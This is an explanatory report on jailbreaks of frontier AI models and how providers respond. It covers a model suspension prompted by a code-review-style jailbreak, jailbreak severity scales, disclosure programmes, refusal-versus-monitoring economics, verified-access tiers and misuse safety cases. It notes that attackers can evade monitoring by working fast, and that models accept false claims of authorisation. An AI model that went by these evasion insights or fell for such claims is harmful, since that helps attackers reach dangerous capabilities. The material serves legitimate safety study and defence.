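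Anthropic replied that its safeguards had never depended on stopping every jailbreak, because it also used monitoring to catch the rest. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading company could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

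Weaker models found the same flaws in tests, which supported Anthropic's position on this particular jailbreak. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. Suspending Fable 5 therefore deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The order also distinguished between people by nationality, which is a very weak indicator of whether someone is planning a break-in.

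However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same request, applied to harder code, might still have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such ability. It also says researchers from the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

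Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic that jailbreaks will keep appearing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security practitioner, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every malicious prompt. People can phrase the same request in infinitely many ways, and any fixed set of rules will miss some of them. The proof doesn't establish how hard a jailbreak is to find, and a provider can still do a great deal to make finding one harder.

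CNAS instead concluded from this that the government needed a standing procedure. Under its proposal, officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge how dangerous it was before choosing a response. Responses would range from a simple repair to checking users' identities and, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. Such a procedure might have led to a milder response in June. For instance, Anthropic could have sent a much wider range of coding requests to a weaker model for a few days while both sides ran their tests.

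### What the repair achieved

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

The repair met the conditions that Peng and colleagues set, but under unusually favourable circumstances. Friendly researchers found the jailbreak within three days, so Anthropic did not have to detect it in its own traffic. The failure seems to have done little damage, since weaker models could do the same work. And nobody could use the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on the repair, because the model was offline the whole time.

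It is hard to tell how long the repair itself took, because the suspension of nearly three weeks also included a review of the evidence, government testing and negotiations. If a repair normally took two weeks and the model stayed in service, attackers who knew of the jailbreak could use it throughout that time.

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it corresponds to the easier half of RapidResponseBench. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for variants of the technique. Some evidence suggests that the safeguards as a whole were strong after the repair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood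 the test, but those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break.

The repair caused extra false positives for programmers, whereas retraining in the benchmark had hardly affected harmless users. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of jailbreak. Few honest people send a chatbot encoded requests or wrap them in elaborate scenarios, so a classifier can block those tricks without troubling many users. But programmers routinely ask a model to read a program and fix what is wrong with it, so blocking a jailbreak that resembles such a request also blocks more legitimate work.

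### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone takes a model offline, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

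An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. If the first criterion, capability gain, scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

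Applied to Amazon's finding, on the facts that Anthropic has published, the criteria come out roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools don't allow, even if he is an expert | None, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Probably low to moderate, with several flaws but only one exploit |
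| Ease of weaponization | Someone with the technique needs little skill or few attempts to turn it into an attack | Moderate, because the request is simple but most of the attack remains to be built |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, because many people might think of it by themselves |

The jailbreak that led to the suspension rates as CJS-0 because its zero for capability gain, in the first row, overrides the other three scores. This rating does not prove that the government overreacted, because the company whose model the government had just restricted led the drafting of the scale, which gives most weight to the argument that the company had made in its own defence. A government assessor who thought the technique might work on harder code would give it at least one point for capability gain, and the other three scores would then count.

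Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools still makes sense, because a jailbreak does little harm if it reveals only what a free scanner would find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have helped attackers a great deal. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, finding it today counts as no gain, because scanners and existing models can already do so.

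Because the baseline moves, scores could fall year after year while the total danger rises. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers everywhere gain new abilities. A jailbreak of a better-guarded model then adds less to what they can already do, so it scores lower. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but not for judging whether the public is getting safer.

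CNAS proposes four criteria of its own. Three resemble Anthropic's and cover how many prompts the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain the method. The fourth, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak lasts for only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task in which the model acts by itself. This is a useful addition because the most damaging intrusions of 2025 and 2026 relied on models that worked for hours.

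A severity level is most useful when it determines how fast the provider must act. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then much of the harm has happened. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, which avoids the weekend delays that Schwartau described. It seems to have published no deadlines for the lower levels.

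### How software flaws are ranked and patched

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber sees that history as partly a warning. CVSS gave security teams a common language, but many teams, including those of the US federal government, also used the scores to set repair deadlines. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is attacking it or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS score reduced risk no better than fixing them in random order.

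Security specialists responded by adding other kinds of evidence. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days, and Resilient Cyber says that using it can achieve the same coverage as CVSS with an eighth of the work. A separate list records flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

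Anthropic's scale measures how easily attackers could use a jailbreak, but its basic score does not include actual use. AI providers could track use better than software makers can, because a software company rarely sees what happens on its customers' machines, while a provider with stored conversations can search them for a reported technique and count how many accounts have tried it. A moderately severe jailbreak that fifty accounts are using today deserves attention before a more severe one that nobody has tried.

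Resilient Cyber adds that the danger depends on where the model is running. The same jailbreak lets an attacker do much less with a customer service chatbot than with an agent that has access to a company's live systems. The provider often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model, so the customers would have to assess that part themselves. In Resilient Cyber's experience, most organisations never did the equivalent part of a CVSS assessment.

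Repairing a safeguard has some advantages over patching software. When a software company publishes a patch, every customer has to install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. An AI provider can update its classifier for all its users at once, without showing anyone the new version. But a retrained classifier only makes the jailbreak less likely to work and may block more harmless requests, whereas a good patch removes the flaw completely and rarely stops honest people from using the program.

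Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should own the scale by which others judge their models, and suggests an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws, though the writer is one of its founding members. So far, the industry has done this work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed its own rating modelled on CVSS.

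### Reporting a jailbreak

A provider can fix a jailbreak only after learning of it, and outsiders often find it first, so companies use bug bounties to encourage them to report it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an early programme that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now permanent. Accepted researchers can submit reports at any time and get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the classifiers in place.

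Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these programmes leave out too many people. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They wrote that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a proper way to report a jailbreak. Both required people who reported jailbreaks related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop them from discussing the jailbreak even after it was fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

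Barton-Cooper had tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In such a case, the developer is told of the jailbreak quickly but may never act on it.

Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as the rapid response experiments showed. Google may be right that the underlying weakness will take years to fix, but that is no reason to ignore a report of a jailbreak that a classifier could block within days.

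Secrecy is useful before the repair because publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. Critics object to permanent secrecy. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an agreement requiring it "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some researchers refuse and publish their findings on social media instead, so a rule meant to keep jailbreaks secret can spread them. Others may be tempted to sell them.

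A non-disclosure agreement can also slow repairs at other companies. The same jailbreak often works on several models, but a researcher who reports it to one company may not be free to warn the rest. Companies can share jailbreaks with each other, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that the Forum's members have exchanged collections of them. Such exchanges help only members, and only if the first company chooses to pass the jailbreak on.

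Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it launched after the suspension, avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, so it may attract fewer specialists who could earn money elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open here than with weapons because of government pressure, not because the risk is greater.

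A similar dispute in computer security was settled long ago. Since 1988, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, told all the affected companies, and published the details after giving them limited time for repairs. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a dedicated organisation that would also grade jailbreaks independently, pay the people who find them from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each developer takes to repair its safeguards.

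## Choosing between refusal, monitoring and verified access

A provider that can ban offenders, warn victims and repair safeguards quickly can accept the risk of answering more requests. How many more depends on the benefits lost by refusing them. The provider can use a simple rule to weigh that loss against the risk of answering one type of request, such as finding flaws in source code. The rule and its numbers are only illustrative.

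### A rule for one type of request

Let p be the chance that a request of this type is malicious, H the harm if the model answers a malicious one, and r the share of that harm that a later response prevents. Let B be the benefit an honest user loses when the model refuses, and m the cost of monitoring per request.

If the model refuses everyone, there is no benefit and no harm. If it answers, the expected benefit is (1 − p)B. The expected harm is pH, and a later response leaves a share 1 − r of it. The provider also pays m. Answering and monitoring is therefore better than refusing when

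(1 − p)B > p(1 − r)H + m

The earlier calculation for Claude Fable 5's safety margin was a special case of this rule, with r and m both zero. It assumed that nothing could reduce the harm after the model had answered.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, H is $1,000,000 and B is $10. Monitoring costs less than one cent per conversation, even with the 390 reviewers in the earlier example at $80,000 a year each. If a later response averts 95% of the harm, the expected remaining harm is $5 per request, which is less than B, so the provider should answer. If a response averts only 20%, the remaining harm is $80 and the provider should refuse. The two options are about equal when a response averts 90% of the harm (r = 0.9).

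H should include only the harm that this model adds. If the offender can get the same answer from another model, refusing protects hardly anyone. Likewise, B should include only what an honest user loses from being blocked. Falling back to a weaker model may reduce that loss from $10 to $2.

The rule has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows p, because a provider can't count the misuse it misses. With r at 0.95, the decision changes if p doubles to 1 in 5,000. r is also uncertain, and published cases make it look too high because they leave out the fast offenders nobody caught.

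When H is catastrophic, no monitor could measure the share of malicious requests precisely enough to apply the rule. If a weapon could do $1 trillion of damage and r were still 0.95, then under the rule, the provider should answer only if fewer than 1 in 5 billion requests were malicious. A provider may therefore reasonably refuse any request that would help much with such a weapon.

Offenders also adapt. If a provider starts answering one type of request, offenders will try to disguise blocked requests as that type. If this raised p to 1 in 1,000, the remaining harm at an r of 0.95 would rise from $5 to $50, and the provider should go back to refusing. Offenders can also lower r by working faster, or by collecting all the answers they need before doing anything suspicious.

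### What Anthropic does with four kinds of request

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request roughly follow this reasoning, although they contain no numbers. Anthropic gives these examples for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow most, but block many as a safety margin |
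| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, moving stolen data, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block all |

Requests in the prohibited category help attackers far more than defenders, so H is high compared with B. But B is not zero, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of these techniques, such as evading security software.

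High-risk requests are harder to decide because they are everyday work for security professionals, so refusing them obstructs a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic writes that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the request can't determine either.

These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware. That fits the rule, since a late response to a long-running fraud can still prevent much of the harm. However, Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities these don't cover.

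Everyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests for exploits, attack tests and scans of compiled programs still go to the weaker Opus models. In effect, Anthropic used to separate requests by whether other models could find the same flaw, which was hard to judge, and now separates them by the type of task, which a classifier can often recognise.

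There are good reasons to treat finding a flaw differently from writing an exploit. A maintainer who learns of a flaw can fix it, which protects the software's users. An attacker who learns of the same flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, and the maintainer may fix it first. A finished exploit removes that delay. Anthropic adds that security specialists and the US government have long considered it beneficial to find flaws and report them responsibly.

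Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, support this distinction. In a test on open-source software, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 found at least one flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5, which any user could already ask to search source code, did so in 79.4%. In a Firefox test that started both models from known crashes, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. The newer model's advantage was in writing exploits, so letting the public use it to find flaws seems to have added little danger. However, the open-source test used programs that already had known crashes, so it could not show whether Mythos 5.1 is better at finding the rare flaws that only top experts can find.

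The policy still hurts some defenders. A security team may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, or to persuade a manager to fix it before other flaws. Verified access is meant for teams like this.

### Verified access

Verified access gives users fewer restrictions once the provider has checked who they are and what they do. It works mainly by lowering p. In the example where a late response averts only 20% of the harm, the provider should refuse when p is 1 in 10,000 but answer when p is below 1 in 80,000. An identity check would therefore justify answering if it kept out more than seven in eight offenders and admitted nearly all honest users. Verified access may also raise r, because a provider that knows an offender's real name can report him and keep him from coming back.

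The model can't do this checking itself. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for security firms. More recently, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October. The programme now includes Mythos 5.2. Its rules, which Anthropic sets out on a help page, are stricter for more dangerous work.

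| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

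An individual applicant must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Approved access covers work on an organisation's own systems, but serving clients requires separate permission, and the clients can't prompt the model themselves.

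OpenAI began a similar programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people who provide more proof. According to OpenAI, users in the Blue tier get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts connections only from approved internet addresses.

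In biology, the providers rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose proposed research fits their mission. They must have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. They must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service and takes their biosafety and security controls into account.

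Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program gives researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, and Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the time Fable 5.1 came out. A laboratory's own controls matter because even a legitimate laboratory may employ someone who would misuse the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both continue to monitor users they have verified. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies to these users by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Every tier of the cyber programme still forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, and any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. OpenAI may still block a Daybreak user's request, slow it down or send it to a weaker model, and both companies can withdraw access.

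### Objections to verified access

One objection is that verification favours large, established organisations. Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team access at all, and a small testing firm without accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at first, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Attackers elsewhere can still use other models, while the people defending hospitals and banks there may not have access to the best ones.

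The companies can reply that ordinary users still get a lot of help. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, and independent researchers can apply for Defense access. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. It runs on Mythos 5.2, so enterprise customers benefit from the stronger model without direct access to it. These are reasonable answers for software companies in rich countries, but these options help much less where the service isn't available or nobody can afford it.

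Another objection concerns privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Their conversations are unusually sensitive because a record of a client's unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Forrester also noted that safety monitoring had moved closer to "potential government visibility". To get Specialized access, a foreign electricity company would have to accept the US government's involvement in reviewing its application.

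Anthropic's main answer is to let organisations that are exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models keep that exemption for internal work in the programme. But it mostly excludes customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, which Anthropic considers important.

Verification also makes an account more attractive to steal, because the thief gets both the reduced restrictions and a trustworthy name. Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't meet the new standard keep ChatGPT but go back to ordinary model access. Individual users need a physical security key that never releases its secret code, so a criminal can't use a fake login page to steal the code.

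Anthropic initially required Defense users to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average, while the AI-assisted break-ins that Anthropic described took two or three hours. From 15 December, the company will no longer accept such keys in this tier.

Better logins don't stop a dishonest employee, or malware that takes over a computer after its owner has logged in. Verification can also go wrong. After a technical fault, OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users and asked them to verify their identity again. Verification can therefore replace some refusals but not monitoring.

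### How refusal and detection help each other

The rule treats refusing and answering as alternatives, but a provider that does both gets more from each.

Repeated refusals can quickly become strong evidence of misuse. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones, and that one user in 10,000 is malicious. Each block multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 90. The probability is about 1% after one block, 45% after two in a row and 99% after three. These figures overstate the case against honest users like the virologist described earlier, so three blocks justify reviewing an account, but not banning it automatically.

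Blocking also gives a monitor more chances to catch an attacker. Suppose he needs ten answers and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. If the model always answers, he makes ten attempts, and the provider catches him 40% of the time. If a classifier blocks nine attempts out of ten, he needs about 100 attempts, and the chance of catching him rises to over 99%. This works only if each answer takes him repeated attempts, and with a universal jailbreak he would need only ten attempts in total.

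Reviewers can set blocked requests aside at first, since the user received no answer. In the earlier example, about 10,000 alerts a day required 280 reviewers. If the classifier had blocked the requests behind 80% of those alerts, the remaining 2,000 would require 56 reviewers. Software could count each account's blocked requests and send the account to a reviewer only when there were many.

Monitoring can also show which blocks are unnecessary. When Anthropic revised its cybersecurity classifier, it sampled related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic then measured how many of these sessions each classifier would block, to check that the revised one would block fewer.

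If a provider blocks every request of some type on every model, it never learns what honest users would have done with the answers. It can learn this at lower risk by allowing such requests on older models or from verified users. But the sample shows only the misuse that the language model detected, so a provider should relax a block gradually and watch for new misuse.

### Turning the evidence into an estimate of risk

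Nobody knows the values of p and r that the rule above requires. A more careful approach is to measure how much longer the safeguards make an attacker take and estimate how many people would give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this approach for a hypothetical developer.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is meant to show that the model isn't capable of the harm, while a control case is meant to show that safeguards prevent a capable model from doing it. The hypothetical developer needs a control case because its model could help a novice cause harm on a large scale.

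The developer's experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a red team to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards, and records how long each member takes. Graders compare every answer with the one the model would have given without safeguards, so a vague answer earns only partial credit.

Banning the red team every few hours would slow the test down, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. It tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for methods that criminals could use but testers legally can't, such as stealing an identity.

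The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice. The test includes this retraining, so a tester may have to find a new jailbreak the next day.

Clymer and colleagues then combine the results in what they call an uplift model. Let n be the number of harmful requests a novice has completed, Q the number he would complete each day without safeguards, and E(n) the extra time he needs to get past the safeguards. If s(t) is his chance of success after working for a time t, then

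s with safeguards (n/Q + E(n)) = s without safeguards (n/Q)

With safeguards, a novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team finds that safeguards add a day for each answer, and five bans add six days each, the project takes 150 days. If half of the people who start would keep going for 20 days but only 2% would for 150, safeguards reduce the number who finish by a factor of 25.

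The developer calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the average chance of success by the number of attempts per year and the damage from a successful attempt. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, since some people would succeed anyway. If the remaining risk is above a limit chosen in advance, the developer doesn't release the model.

The red team continues its work after release, because outsiders will keep finding new attacks. The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, and to restrict access to the model if nothing else works. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects.

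The weakest inputs are the ones no one can test, so experts have to guess how many people attempt such an attack each year, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do. Risk is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage, so if there are ten times as many attempts as the experts think, the risk is ten times as high. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is better than having no model. They also warn against choosing the most cautious value for every input, because the model might then raise alarms so often that companies stop taking it seriously.

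The model also treats attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak helps every attacker at once. It considers only novices with less than $30,000, while the worrying biology cases that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved working scientists. A developer would need a separate argument for skilled users, which is one reason to limit what those users can do without verification.

The time measurements may go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only hours to find serious jailbreaks in 2026, which suggests that the extra time E(n) could be short for experts and anyone who copies their methods. A project also needs fewer answers from a more capable model. The model assumes that any successful attempt takes at least two weeks, and the three-month delay in the simulation depends on projects being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't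 repair its safeguards in time if a few requests could cause the harm within days, and they leave that problem open.
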